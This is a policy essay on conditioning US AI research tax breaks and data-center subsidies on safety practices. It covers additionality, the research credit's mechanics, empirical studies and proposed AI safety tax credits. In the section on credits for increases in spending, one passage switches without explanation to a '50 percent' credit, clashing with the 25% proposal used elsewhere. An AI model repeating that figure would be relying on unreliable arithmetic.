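# Should public subsidies for AI research be conditioned on safety practices?

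## Public support for AI and the test of additionality

Governments pay for part of the research and construction behind artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the federal government lowers companies' taxes when they spend on research or equipment, many states let data centers buy servers free of sales tax, and public programs give out computing time, land and grants. Very little of this support depends on how a company tests its AI models or guards them against theft. One proposal would tie the support to these practices. Some critics would rather abolish the support. Others, chiefly at free-market research groups, argue that the biggest items are ordinary tax rules and should carry no conditions.

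The argument has intensified because private spending and tax relief have grown together. Goldman Sachs expects AI spending in 2026 to approach $600 billion in the United States and $1 trillion worldwide (Faler, *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, 2026). A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research in the year they pay for it. Budget forecasters put corporate tax payments down 25%, or $96 billion, though the end of a one-time charge on overseas profits explains some of the fall. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group, counted $83 billion in federal tax breaks for 2025 at six companies, five of them in technology (*Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year*, 2026).

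Several members of Congress want to scale back this support. Sen. Mark Warner, a Democrat, would deny the immediate write-off to AI data centers unless their buildings earn a high environmental rating. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would deny it to new data centers in general. Sen. Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would impose a federal tax equal to 100% of any state or local incentive, according to Staver's *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, which puts new tax questions on the agenda for 2027. These plans address energy, land, jobs and public money, but not the safety of the models.

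The main forms of support are as follows. Federal amounts are fiscal 2026 estimates from the US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* and cover all industries, not just AI. State amounts come from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business incentives, as reported by News From The States. A dash means the Treasury doesn't list the item separately.

| Support | Who gives it | Who gets it | Rough yearly value | Safety conditions |
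|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit (a cut in tax equal to a share of research spending) | Federal government | Firms with qualifying research | $36.5 billion | None |
| Expensing of research (full deduction in the first year) | Federal government | Firms doing research in the US | $47.3 billion | None |
| Bonus depreciation and other fast write-offs of equipment | Federal government | Buyers of servers, chips and other machinery | $81.7 billion | None |
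| Data center tax exemptions | States and localities | Data center owners and users | $1 billion or more each in Georgia, Virginia and Texas | Generally none on AI models |
| Chip-factory tax credit and grants | Federal government | Semiconductor makers | $2.3 billion (credit only) | Security terms, none on AI models |
| Charitable status | Federal and state governments | Nonprofit AI organizations | — | For OpenAI, terms from state attorneys general |
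| Compute grants (free or discounted computing time) | Public computing programs | Mostly researchers | — | Vary by program |
| Federal land | Federal government | Data center developers | — | An order of January 2025 set safety terms |

Adding up the column would give a misleading total. The Treasury gives no grand total because repealing one provision changes the cost of the others. Its yearly figures also overstate the lasting cost of a new write-off, since companies pay much of the postponed tax later. The estimate for research expensing, for example, drops from $47.3 billion in 2026 to $4.4 billion in 2030. The state figures are incomplete because fourteen states do not disclose what their data center tax breaks cost.

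### Additionality and windfall

A subsidy is something of value that a government gives to an activity on better terms than its ordinary rules would provide. It may be cash, a benefit in kind, or what budget officials call a tax expenditure, which is revenue the government gives up, compared with a normal tax, through a special credit, deduction or exemption. A safety condition is a requirement attached to a subsidy. It may oblige a company to evaluate its models (run structured tests of their abilities, including dangerous ones), to meet security standards, or to give outside researchers access.

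Additionality is the activity that happens because of public support and would not have happened without it. Suppose a firm plans to spend $10 billion on research. The government gives it $1 billion, and the firm ends up spending $10.3 billion. The extra research comes to $0.3 billion, so

(10.3 − 10) ÷ 1 = 0.30,

and each public dollar has bought 30 cents of additional research. The other 70 cents are windfall, the part of a subsidy that pays for what the recipient would have done anyway.

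The $10 billion is the figure in this calculation that is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what a firm would have spent without the subsidy. Estimates vary widely with the method. A study for the State of Georgia attributed 30% of data center construction there to the state's tax exemption, while an earlier study, in 2022, had simply assumed 90%.

Georgia's 30% is also a different quantity from the 30 cents in the example, because it is a share of all construction, and the exemption costs only a fraction of what a data center costs. If the exemption were worth 7 cents per dollar of construction, $100 of construction would cost the state $7 in lost tax and include $30 that the exemption had brought in, or more than $4 of construction per dollar of lost tax. By contrast, only 3% of the research firm's total spending is due to the subsidy. A claim that a subsidy "causes" some percentage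 of an activity is therefore of little use without the cost of the subsidy.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) estimates that the research credit increases research nationally by an average of 8.6% to 34.3%, compared with write-offs alone. The credit's effective rate is 8.2%, so even the low estimate implies roughly a dollar of research per dollar of credit, well above the 30 cents in the example. But these averages cover all industries, and the range is wide because economists disagree about how strongly research responds to its cost.

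### When a condition binds

A company can escape a condition on a subsidy by turning the subsidy down. It will accept only if

value of the support > extra cost of compliance + cost of delay.

The last term is easy to overlook. Evaluators need time with a model before its release, and a developer that waits for them may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner.

A hypothetical developer is offered a $1 billion subsidy. The condition requires outside evaluation and tighter security, which cost $200 million, and delays a new model by two weeks. If each day of delay costs $20 million, the delay costs $280 million and the whole condition $480 million. The developer accepts because it is still $520 million better off. If the evaluation takes sixty days instead, the delay raises the total cost to $1.4 billion, and the developer declines. It would break even at a delay of 40 days. These figures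 are invented, but if the real proportions are similar, the speed of the evaluators matters more to the outcome than the price of the tests.

A condition changes a company's conduct only if it requires more than the company already does and the extra work costs less than the support is worth. A company that already runs the required tests will accept the condition and change nothing, so the public will pay for safety work that would have happened anyway.

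The value of the support also varies a good deal between companies. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make profits and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia profit from selling the infrastructure. A company with no tax bill cannot use an income tax credit this year. It can generally carry the credit forward for up to 20 years, but a $100 million credit usable only in five years is worth about $62 million today at a 10% discount rate. A condition on income tax benefits may therefore have the least force at some of the companies that train the most capable models. A sales tax exemption does not have this weakness, because its value does not depend on profit.

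Some developers will also be more likely than others to refuse. Those with the most to lose from a delay are probably near the front of the race, and their models may most need testing.

### The puzzle of low additionality

In the earlier example, a firm receives $1 billion and does $0.3 billion of extra research, which is poor value as a way of buying research. If Congress attached a safety condition and the firm refused it, research would fall from $10.3 billion to $10 billion, and the Treasury would keep its $1 billion. If each public dollar had instead produced $1.50 of extra research, the same refusal would have reduced research by $1.5 billion. Low additionality weakens the case for paying the subsidy, but it also means the government risks little research by attaching a safety condition.

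A billion-dollar subsidy is worth the same to a firm's shareholders whether or not it changes the firm's research plans. The firm's incentive to accept a safety condition therefore depends on the size of the payment, even when additionality is low. Additionality determines how much research the government risks losing if it insists on the condition and the firm turns the subsidy down.

How low additionality is for AI remains uncertain. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Faler that the idea of tax law driving the boom "doesn't pass the laugh test", because companies are building in the hope of large profits. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) gives him some support. It finds that bonus depreciation raises investment, but particularly at small and financially constrained firms, and the biggest AI spenders are not small. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson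 (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, expect Warner's bill to discourage some data centers at the margin. However, their model, built at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors broad and neutral taxes, estimates the long-run loss to the economy at less than 0.05%. None of this evidence separates out research on frontier models. Gardner's account is plausible for the largest companies, but it rests more on their motives than on measurement.

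If he is right, repeal is the obvious alternative to a condition. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff argue that demand is strong enough for companies to build data centers without help from the tax code. In *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise calls for Congress to repeal or roll back federal tax support. Anyone who defends a condition by arguing that refusal would reduce research only slightly has to explain why the government should keep paying at all.

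The answer depends on what the public gets for its billion. With a condition in place it gets $0.3 billion of extra research plus whatever the safety work is worth. The Congressional Research Service reports that research typically returns two to four times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it, because others learn from the results. If the extra research is worth twice its cost, the public gets $0.6 billion of value, and the safety gain has to be worth another $0.4 billion before the condition beats repeal. At four times its cost the research is worth $1.2 billion and the subsidy pays for itself with no condition at all. (Someone who regards the windfall as a mere transfer from taxpayers to shareholders would set an easier test.)

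These ratios may not hold for AI. Firms racing each other to a discovery can also do more research than is best for society. The Congressional Research Service names such rivalry as a possible source of overinvestment, although it finds that the benefits outweigh it across the economy as a whole. Anyone who thinks the AI race leads to overinvestment will value the extra $0.3 billion at less than its cost and lean towards repeal.

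A general safety law would apply to developers that refuse public money as well as those that take it, and it would not require the government to pay a windfall. The case for conditions on subsidies is strongest where such a law lacks the votes, or where the support will continue anyway.

### What counts as a subsidy

The argument so far has assumed that the support is a subsidy, which many tax specialists deny for the largest items. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that generally available exemptions for business inputs move the tax code towards a more neutral base. The reasoning is that a sales tax should fall once, on the final customer. If a data center pays sales tax on its servers, the tax enters the price of its services, and the customer may then pay sales tax on that price too, an effect economists call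 pyramiding.

Expensing has a similar defense. Under ordinary depreciation, a company pays for a machine today and deducts the cost over several years. Inflation and the delay reduce the value of those deductions. The Tax Foundation argues that this overstates profit and so penalizes investments that would only just break even. On this view, the immediate write-off removes that penalty rather than giving firms a favor. In *The “Windfall” Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, Michel rejects the word "windfall" because the rule lets firms deduct a cost when they incur it.

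ITEP calculates the tax a company would owe on its profit at the 21% rate and counts any shortfall as a tax break. The method is transparent and easy to apply across companies, but it also counts tax reductions that have nothing to do with AI. JPMorgan Chase, a bank, is one of the six companies counted in the $83 billion.

The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the tax treatment of wages. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for ITEP, compare a machine that costs $500,000 over ten years with a worker who costs the same. The company deducts the machine's cost at once and the worker's year by year, so, they argue, the tax code favors machines. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, replies for the Tax Foundation that companies have always deducted wages in full, and that expensing merely gives short-lived equipment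 the same treatment. ITEP's objection is much stronger against debt-financed data centers than against expensing in general. A company that pays cash for a machine deducts the cost as it spends the money, just as it does with wages. If it instead borrows and repays over ten years, as in ITEP's example, it deducts the cost long before it has paid, and deducts the interest too.

The US Treasury measures tax expenditures against two baselines, and fast write-offs of equipment count under only one. They cost $81.7 billion in 2026 under the "normal tax" baseline but nothing under the "reference tax law" baseline, which treats accelerated depreciation as part of the ordinary system. The research credit counts under both.

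The value of a write-off also limits what a condition on it could achieve. If a company buys $10 billion of chips, the deduction eventually saves it $2.1 billion at a 21% tax rate, whether the company takes it quickly or slowly. Deducting everything at once, instead of evenly over five years, cuts the first year's tax by a further $1.7 billion, but most of that tax is only postponed. At 5% interest, the real gain is about $190 million, and the company would weigh that smaller sum against the cost of a safety condition. Lautz and colleagues estimate a similar shift in timing, with Warner's bill raising $6.9 billion in 2027 and beginning to lose money in 2034.

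People who see expensing as neutral regard a condition on it as an extra tax on companies that do not comply, and they consider the tax code a clumsy place for one. Warner's bill would apply to data centers that are at least 20% devoted to AI, and Lautz and colleagues object that it does not specify how to determine that share. The objection about measurement is fair, but the objection that the condition is a tax has less force, because the company faces the same choice, with the same money at stake, whether the condition is called a lost subsidy or a new tax.

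Other tax breaks are harder to defend as neutral. Michel's argument covers generally available exemptions, but the Tax Foundation reports that states often limit the data center exemption to facilities that meet certain thresholds, and an exemption limited in this way is not general in his sense. The research credit is even less neutral. The Congressional Research Service estimates that expensing alone reduces the corporate-level tax on new research to zero, and adding the credit lowers the overall rate, including shareholder taxes, to minus 30.3%. The credit is usually defended on the grounds that research benefits people other than the firm that pays for it, which is an argument for subsidizing research and therefore assumes that the credit is a subsidy.

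## The US research tax credit and immediate write-offs

Congress created the research credit in 1981, partly out of fear that the US economy was falling behind Japan and West Germany, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. The credit was temporary at first, and Congress renewed it many times before making it permanent in 2015. An AI developer can use the credit, expensing of research, and bonus depreciation of equipment, but for different costs.

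### Which AI costs qualify

The Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* covers only research that seeks technological information to help create new or improved products, processes or software. Substantially all of the work must consist of experiments aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality. The credit excludes research done abroad, research after commercial production has begun, routine data collection, ordinary quality-control testing, and work that someone else funds.

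Training a new model probably fits this description, because developers try designs and data mixtures without knowing which will work. The tests apply to each product separately, so work on a successor can qualify while the older model is on sale. It is less clear whether testing a model qualifies. Experiments to make a model more reliable may count, but a routine check of a finished model probably does not.

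The credit covers researchers' wages, supplies, 65% of payments to outside contractors, and payments to another person "for the right to use computers" in research. It does not cover the chips and servers a developer buys, because the statute excludes from "supplies" any property that a company depreciates. Both rules remain in force after the 2025 tax law, according to the current text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities*.

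| AI cost | Research credit | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for research in the US | Yes | In full, first year |
| Rented computing for research | In principle | In full, first year |
| Research by US contractors | On 65% of the payment | In full, first year |
| Purchased chips and servers | No | In full, first year (bonus depreciation) |
| Data center buildings | No | Generally over many years |

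A Treasury regulation from 1989, when researchers shared time on mainframes, limits when rented computing qualifies for the credit. Someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user. The Tax Adviser notes that the Treasury has never defined "primary" for this purpose or updated the rule for cloud computing. If "primary" means more than half of the use, a developer that buys occasional hours on a shared cloud qualifies, but one that reserves a whole cluster for months probably doesn't. Frontier developers tend to need whole clusters, so the credit may not cover one of the largest costs of a training run. The Treasury could settle this by regulation, because the statute leaves the details of computer rental to it.

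A firm that rents out computers must reduce the research credit it claims for renting substantially identical ones. A cloud company that leases servers from a supplier while selling similar capacity to customers may therefore get little credit for the lease.

### The simplified credit, step by step

Companies can choose between two formulas. The regular credit is 20% of spending above a base amount tied to the firm's past research and sales. But the base can't be less than half of the current year's spending. The Congressional Research Service finds that this floor applies to nearly all firms, which cuts their effective rate to 10%.

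The alternative simplified credit depends only on research spending:

credit = 14% × (this year's spending − half the average of the previous three years).

A developer that spends $10 billion on qualifying research this year, after averaging $6 billion over the previous three, would get a credit of 14% of the amount above half that average. That is 14% of $7 billion, or $0.98 billion. A company with no qualifying research in one of those three years gets 6% of its current qualifying spending instead.

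An extra dollar of research spending raises this year's credit by 14 cents, but it also raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. Because the credit covers only spending above half that average, the company loses 2.3 cents of credit a year (14% of about 17 cents), or 7 cents in all. The net gain is 7 cents, or about 8 cents if the later losses are discounted at 10% a year. The Congressional Research Service also puts the effective rate of the simplified credit at about 8%.

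The formula gives relatively large credits to companies that are growing fast. A firm with flat spending receives 7% of its research budget, the developer in the example receives 9.8%, and a firm that doubles its research every year receives 12%, though all three would receive the same amount for spending one more dollar. The larger credit rewards growth whether or not the credit contributed to it, and AI developers have been growing very fast. Congress meant the base amount to direct the credit to additional research. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this failed and that a flat credit on all research would work equally well.

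### Deductions after the July 2025 law

The 2017 tax law required companies, from 2022, to spread their deductions for domestic research costs over five years and for foreign research costs over fifteen. A law signed on July 4, 2025 restored the full first-year deduction for domestic research in tax years beginning after December 31, 2024, according to the accounting firm Plante Moran's *R&D tax credits got simpler at federal level. Not in the states* (2026).

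The five-year rule allowed a deduction of only 10% in the first year, because it treated spending as if it had happened at midyear. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) gives the example of a company that spends $304 million on research. Writing this off immediately saves the company $63.8 million in tax at once. Under the five-year rule, it saved $6.4 million in the first year and the rest later, for a total present value of $53.0 million.

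Expensing therefore improved the company's cash position by $57.4 million in the first year, but its lasting gain was $10.8 million, or 3.6 cents per dollar of research. That is less than half the effective rate of the credit. Companies keep most of a deduction's value even when they have to wait for it, so the total tax saved by deducting research overstates the benefit of expensing relative to the credit. Cowx and colleagues put that total at about $69 billion in 2021, against $22.4 billion of research credits.

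Bonus depreciation does the same for equipment. It was due to phase out, but the 2025 law made the full first-year write-off permanent. On a single purchase, a company gains only by paying tax later. If it buys more servers every year, it postpones more tax on new purchases than comes due on old ones, so its total postponed tax keeps growing until its purchases slow down. In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, an ITEP brief, Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) compare the result to an interest-free loan from the government.

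### What the largest companies saved

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion of US profit for 2025 and paid 4.9% of it in federal income tax, according to *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner 2026). At the full 21% rate, they would have paid $51 billion more. Wamhoff and Gardner used the companies' disclosures to calculate how much of that difference came from each type of tax break.

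| Tax break, four companies, 2025 | Amount | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated depreciation | $15.3 billion | Postpones tax |
| Effectively retroactive research expensing | $13.8 billion | Postpones tax |
| Stock options | $9.7 billion | Lowers tax for good |
| Research credit | $8.8 billion | Lowers tax for good |
| Lower rate on certain foreign sales | $4.5 billion | Lowers tax for good |
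| Losses from earlier years | $0.2 billion | Uses old deductions |

The items add up to slightly more than $51 billion because the companies also reported other items that raised their tax. More than half of the total is postponed tax. None of it is specific to AI. Tesla, for example, makes cars, and Amazon's equipment includes warehouse machinery as well as servers.

ITEP later extended the count to other companies. Microsoft came first with $18.7 billion of tax breaks in 2025, followed by Alphabet with $18.4 billion, Amazon with $17.4 billion and Meta with $13.7 billion. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, had $6.8 billion.

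From 2022 to 2024, companies built up research costs that they could deduct only gradually, and the 2025 law retroactively let them deduct the remainder early. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the revenue loss at $67 billion in 2026 alone, in an analysis that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office released in *Warren Publishes New Joint Tax Committee Analysis* (2025). The companies had already done this research, so the break could not encourage it. At most, the cash may have helped firms short of money pay for new projects.

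The $67 billion overstates the lasting cost, since companies would have claimed these deductions by about 2029 anyway. A future safety condition would also affect little of this money, because companies will have claimed much of the retroactive relief before any new law could take effect.

A separate minimum tax can reduce the value of these breaks. It applies to companies with average profits above $1 billion and equals 15% of the profits they report to shareholders, with exceptions that include accelerated depreciation. Meta said this tax would reduce its savings from the 2025 law by about $16 billion. The Treasury has since proposed to exempt the retroactive research deductions, and Wamhoff and Gardner consider that proposal contrary to the statute.

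### Developers without a tax bill

Ramzanali noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still unprofitable as of October 2026. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company holds in unused credits. xAI may be able to use its tax breaks sooner than the other two because it is part of SpaceX, and a corporate group that files a single return can generally use one member's losses to offset another's profits.

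A standalone developer may get little benefit from its old credits even in its first profitable year. Suppose it has accumulated $10 billion of losses and $2 billion of credits, and then earns $5 billion. The losses apply first and can offset up to 80% of taxable income, which leaves $1 billion taxable and a tax bill of $210 million. Credits can cover about three-quarters of that bill, so the developer uses roughly $158 million of its $2 billion in credits.

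The startup option lets a firm use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll tax, but only if its annual receipts are no more than $5 million, so it doesn't help companies of this kind.

Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, measured how much such waiting costs firms. Between 2012 and 2016, the average firm nominally received 41 cents of tax benefit per dollar of research but realized 36 cents in present value. Young, small firms that were losing money realized 23 cents. The amounts would be lower today because the corporate rate was then 35%. The figure for young, small firms may not fit OpenAI and Anthropic, which are young but not small.

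An unprofitable developer might tolerate losing a credit that it cannot yet use, but losing expensing could matter a great deal to it. Take a hypothetical company with $10 billion of revenue, $12 billion of research costs and $3 billion of other costs. It loses $5 billion, and with expensing it owes no tax. In its first year under the five-year rule, it could have deducted only $1.2 billion of the research, leaving $5.8 billion of taxable income and a tax bill of about $1.2 billion before any old losses or credits. Expensing is therefore an exception to the earlier point that income tax benefits matter little to unprofitable developers.

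The owner of a server claims bonus depreciation, and unprofitable developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Some of the benefit may reach them through lower prices, but a safety condition on the write-off would apply first to the cloud company, which may know little about how its customers test their models.

### Borrowing to build data centers

Companies can deduct the interest they pay to lenders but not the dividends they pay to shareholders. Combined with an immediate write-off, the interest deduction can make a loan-funded investment attractive even when it earns less than the interest on the loan.

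Suppose a company buys $100 of servers, which wear out after a year. The write-off saves $21 of tax at once, so the company borrows the remaining $79 at 6% interest. A year later it owes $83.74. It pays 21% tax on what the servers have earned, but deducts the $4.74 of interest, which saves about $1. It breaks even if the servers bring in $104.74, so a return of 4.74% is enough to cover a loan at 6%. If the company had used its shareholders' money instead, and they also wanted 6%, the servers would have had to earn the full 6%.

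The Congressional Research Service reports the same effect for research. Debt financing lowers the effective tax rate on new research from the minus 30.3% mentioned earlier to minus 47.2%. The 2025 law increased this advantage by allowing larger interest deductions.

Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this treatment encourages companies to borrow for AI data centers and raises financial risks. It leaves out the lender, who may owe tax on the interest. If borrower and lender face the same tax rate, that tax offsets the borrower's interest deduction, and the government loses nothing overall. But companies often borrow from tax-exempt lenders, as the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers should not increase tax subsidies for borrowing* points out, and then nothing offsets the deduction. Congress could remove this advantage while keeping immediate write-offs by limiting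 interest deductions on equipment that a company has already written off.

### How much research the tax breaks add

The most favorable evidence comes from the United Kingdom, which in 2008 roughly doubled the size limits below which a firm could claim a more generous research deduction. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues compared firms with assets just below the new limit of €86 million with firms just above it. These firms are much alike apart from their tax treatment, so a sudden difference at the limit is good evidence that the tax relief caused it.

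Patenting rose by about 76% among the firms under the limit, though from a low base of 0.066 patents per firm a year. A 1% fall in the cost of research led to roughly 4% more research. Firms may relabel ordinary spending as research to get the relief, and counting patents guards against this common problem. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a similar study of China in which about 30% of the apparent increase in research was relabeling.

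The response was concentrated in industries where firms hold little cash. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying the result to firms of every size. They estimate that each pound of relief for large companies produced £1.90 of research, but they had to assume how strongly those companies respond, and based this on the low end of their findings for smaller firms.

The OECD's *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023) has better evidence on size. It combines confidential company data from 21 countries, not including the United States, to track research spending as tax rules changed between 2000 and 2019. Each unit of tax support produced about 1.4 units of research overall. The figure was 1.6 for small firms, 1.4 for medium-sized firms and 0.4 for large ones. The gap arose mainly because small firms did less research to begin with, not because of their size as such. Tax support also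 raised experimental development more than three times as much as it raised basic and applied research.

In 2022, the United States began requiring companies to deduct research spending over five years instead of immediately. The rule applied first to companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, and later to those whose year ended between September and November. Comparing the two groups, Cowx and colleagues found that research spending fell by 4.5% on average at the companies affected first, and by 11.6% at the most research-intensive of them, an $18 billion drop in one year for that group. Firms short of money made cuts, while those with ample funds largely maintained their research spending.

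In the $304 million example, the five-year rule raised the after-tax cost of research by about 4.5%, and the average fall in spending was roughly the same percentage. That response is much weaker than the British one and below the 2% to 4% fall for each 1% rise in cost that the Congressional Research Service takes from recent studies. The measured response may understate the long-run effect, because many managers expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect, and companies can't quickly shrink a research staff.

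None of these studies isolates AI. The largest AI companies resemble the firms that responded least, since they are big, had ample funds and already did a great deal of research. But the OECD's "large" category describes them only loosely. It began at 250 employees in a VoxEU column on earlier results from the same project, and Alphabet is hundreds of times that size. If the OECD's ratio of 0.4 for large firms applied, the $8.8 billion of research credits at the four companies would have bought about $3.5 billion of extra research, and the other $5.3 billion would have been a windfall. At the overall ratio of 1.4, the same credits would have bought $12.3 billion. The lower figure seems the better guess for these companies, but it is not based on direct measurement.

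The credit's value also depends on the kind of spending. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $2 billion for wages and $8 billion for buying chips. Only the wages earn the credit, so an effective rate of 8.2% on wages is 1.6% of the whole budget. Estimates from industries that spend mostly on wages would then overstate the credit's influence on this developer.

If experienced AI researchers are scarce, a subsidy may raise their pay more than it raises the amount of research. The VoxEU column reported no such effect on wages in the countries it covered, but the result could differ in a field with few specialists. Some earlier American studies reviewed by Cowx and colleagues found that research credits mainly change where companies do research and what kind they do, rather than how much. A developer that lost the credit might therefore move some work abroad, where the American conditions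 would not apply, though that research would not qualify for the federal credit and the developer would have to deduct its costs more slowly.

The credit's effect on unprofitable developers is harder to predict. They depend on outside money, as many of the responsive British firms did, but the American credit pays them nothing until they owe tax. The OECD found that firms responded almost twice as strongly where governments paid refunds to loss-making companies, and three times as strongly where firms could use the relief against payroll taxes. A refundable credit would probably lead to more research at OpenAI or Anthropic than the present one does, but it would cost the government more.

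The threat of losing the write-offs might affect construction more than research at profitable companies. When the five-year rule raised their tax bills, American firms with ample funds cut share buybacks and capital investment instead of research. For a company building data centers, capital investment includes the servers it uses to train its models.

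## Tying a tax credit to AI safety

None of the tax breaks described so far depends on how a developer tests or protects its models. Congress could change this by creating a credit for safety research, which would require the tax agency to decide which research is about safety. It could also add a safety condition to a credit that companies already claim, and reduce or deny the credit to those that don't comply. An agency would then have to check how each company tests or protects its models, regardless of how the company labels its spending.

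### A credit for safety research

In March 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a plan for Congress to give AI developers a 25% tax credit on qualifying research. To receive the credit, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them) and maintain a public scaling policy, a document explaining how it will test and protect its models as they become more capable. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

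The group pitched the plan to Republicans for that year's budget bill. Axios reported that lawmakers would probably find an incentive easier to accept than a rule, because Republicans had virtually no appetite for regulating AI. Congress passed the bill in July without the credit.

Supporters of a credit often cite OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, writes that the team received 1% to 2%. Arbel argues that AI companies have plenty of money and that a credit would work by changing how they allocate it. With a credit, a research director deciding which team gets new chips would have a reason to favor the safety team.

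The strength of the incentive depends on what else the company could do with the chips. If the safety team uses $100 million of computing, a 25% credit returns $25 million to the company. If the product team could earn $40 million more from the same chips, the company still makes $15 million more by giving them to the product team. A credit of this size can change close decisions, but a fall from 20% to 2% suggests that OpenAI's decision was not close.

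Requiring a scaling policy would change little at the leading companies. Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the advocacy group's own explainer, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies. The requirement would have more effect on developers that had none.

### What the 25% applies to

The proposal does not specify whether the credit covers all qualifying research or only the increase over the previous year. Haykel's example suggests it covers all of it, since a fictional developer called Matrix spends $40 million and receives 25% of that, or $10 million. But Haykel then treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which at a 21% rate would save Matrix only $2.1 million, rather than the full $10 million it would save with a true credit.

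If a 50 percent tax credit covers only spending above the previous year's level, its value depends heavily on timing. A developer that spends $60 million every year gets nothing. Another that alternates between $40 million and $80 million spends the same on average but collects $20 million every second year.

A credit that covers only the increase in safety research spending over the previous year gives developers almost no incentive to spend more. An extra dollar earns 25 cents of credit this year but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so a developer whose spending keeps growing loses 25 cents of credit next year. At a 10% discount rate, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, which leaves a net gain of about 2 cents.

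A fixed baseline, such as a developer's average spending over three years before the law, would avoid both problems. The credit would then pay 25 cents for each dollar above the baseline, and a higher budget this year would not reduce next year's credit. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. After several years of growth, much of the credit would pay for research the developer would have done anyway.

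### Relabeling capability research

Suppose a developer spent $40 million on safety research last year and plans to spend the same this year, alongside $1 billion on making its models more capable. Part of the $1 billion pays for training models to follow instructions reliably. This improves the product, but the developer could also describe it as alignment, which is work to make AI systems act in line with human values. The table shows the credit the developer could claim by reclassifying some of this work as safety spending without changing any research.

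| Work relabeled as safety | Reported safety spending | Credit on all safety spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | None | None |
| $1 million | $41 million | $10.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $100 million | $140 million | $35 million | $25 million |

When the credit covers all spending, relabeling $1 million is enough to gain more than $10 million in credit. Limiting the credit to the increase in spending removes that jump but still pays 25 cents for every relabeled dollar.

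The developer would not necessarily be lying. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including robustness, transparency and "human-AI collaboration", and research that makes a coding assistant easier to work with might fit the last. Arbel accepts that safety and capability overlap, and cites studies finding that many safety benchmarks largely track a model's general ability.

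Arbel replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to redirect a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputation. This is a fair answer to the fear that companies will spend safety money on capabilities, but it doesn't address the developer in the table, which does the research it had already planned and changes only the paperwork. Tax secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to notice. Firms do take such opportunities. The Chinese study mentioned earlier attributed about 30% of an apparent rise in research to relabeling.

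The requirement to publish is probably the best safeguard in the proposal. A developer that relabels valuable capability research as safety research would have to show the results to its competitors, which could easily cost it more than 25 cents on the dollar. This protection depends on how strictly redaction is limited, because the details a developer would most like to hide from rivals may also be the ones it can call sensitive.

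Congress could also bar companies from claiming both the safety credit and the ordinary research credit on the same spending. For each dollar of research it relabeled as safety work, a company using the simplified formula would then gain 25 cents of safety credit but lose 14 cents of this year's research credit, for a net gain of 11 cents instead of 25.

A smaller tax benefit would give companies less reason to relabel other work as safety research, but it would also encourage less safety research. In *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong sketched an additional deduction equal to half of a safety researcher's salary. At a 21% tax rate, this would save the employer 10.5% of the salary in tax. The contributor had so far seen more problems than benefits in the idea.

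### Credits for customers and repayment by unsafe developers

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They attribute the gap to companies keeping the rewards while society bears the gravest risks. They propose a tax credit for safety research, a tax incentive for customers who buy secure AI products, and a requirement that developers that prove unsafe repay their tax benefits. The repaid money would fund public safety work.

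Arbel suggests a 10% credit for businesses and individuals that subscribe to certified AI services. A business that spent $1 million on them would save $100,000 in tax. The credit would help certified developers win customers even if they had no taxable profits, and it would reach foreign companies that sell in the United States. Arbel models the credit on the tax relief for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign products for American buyers.

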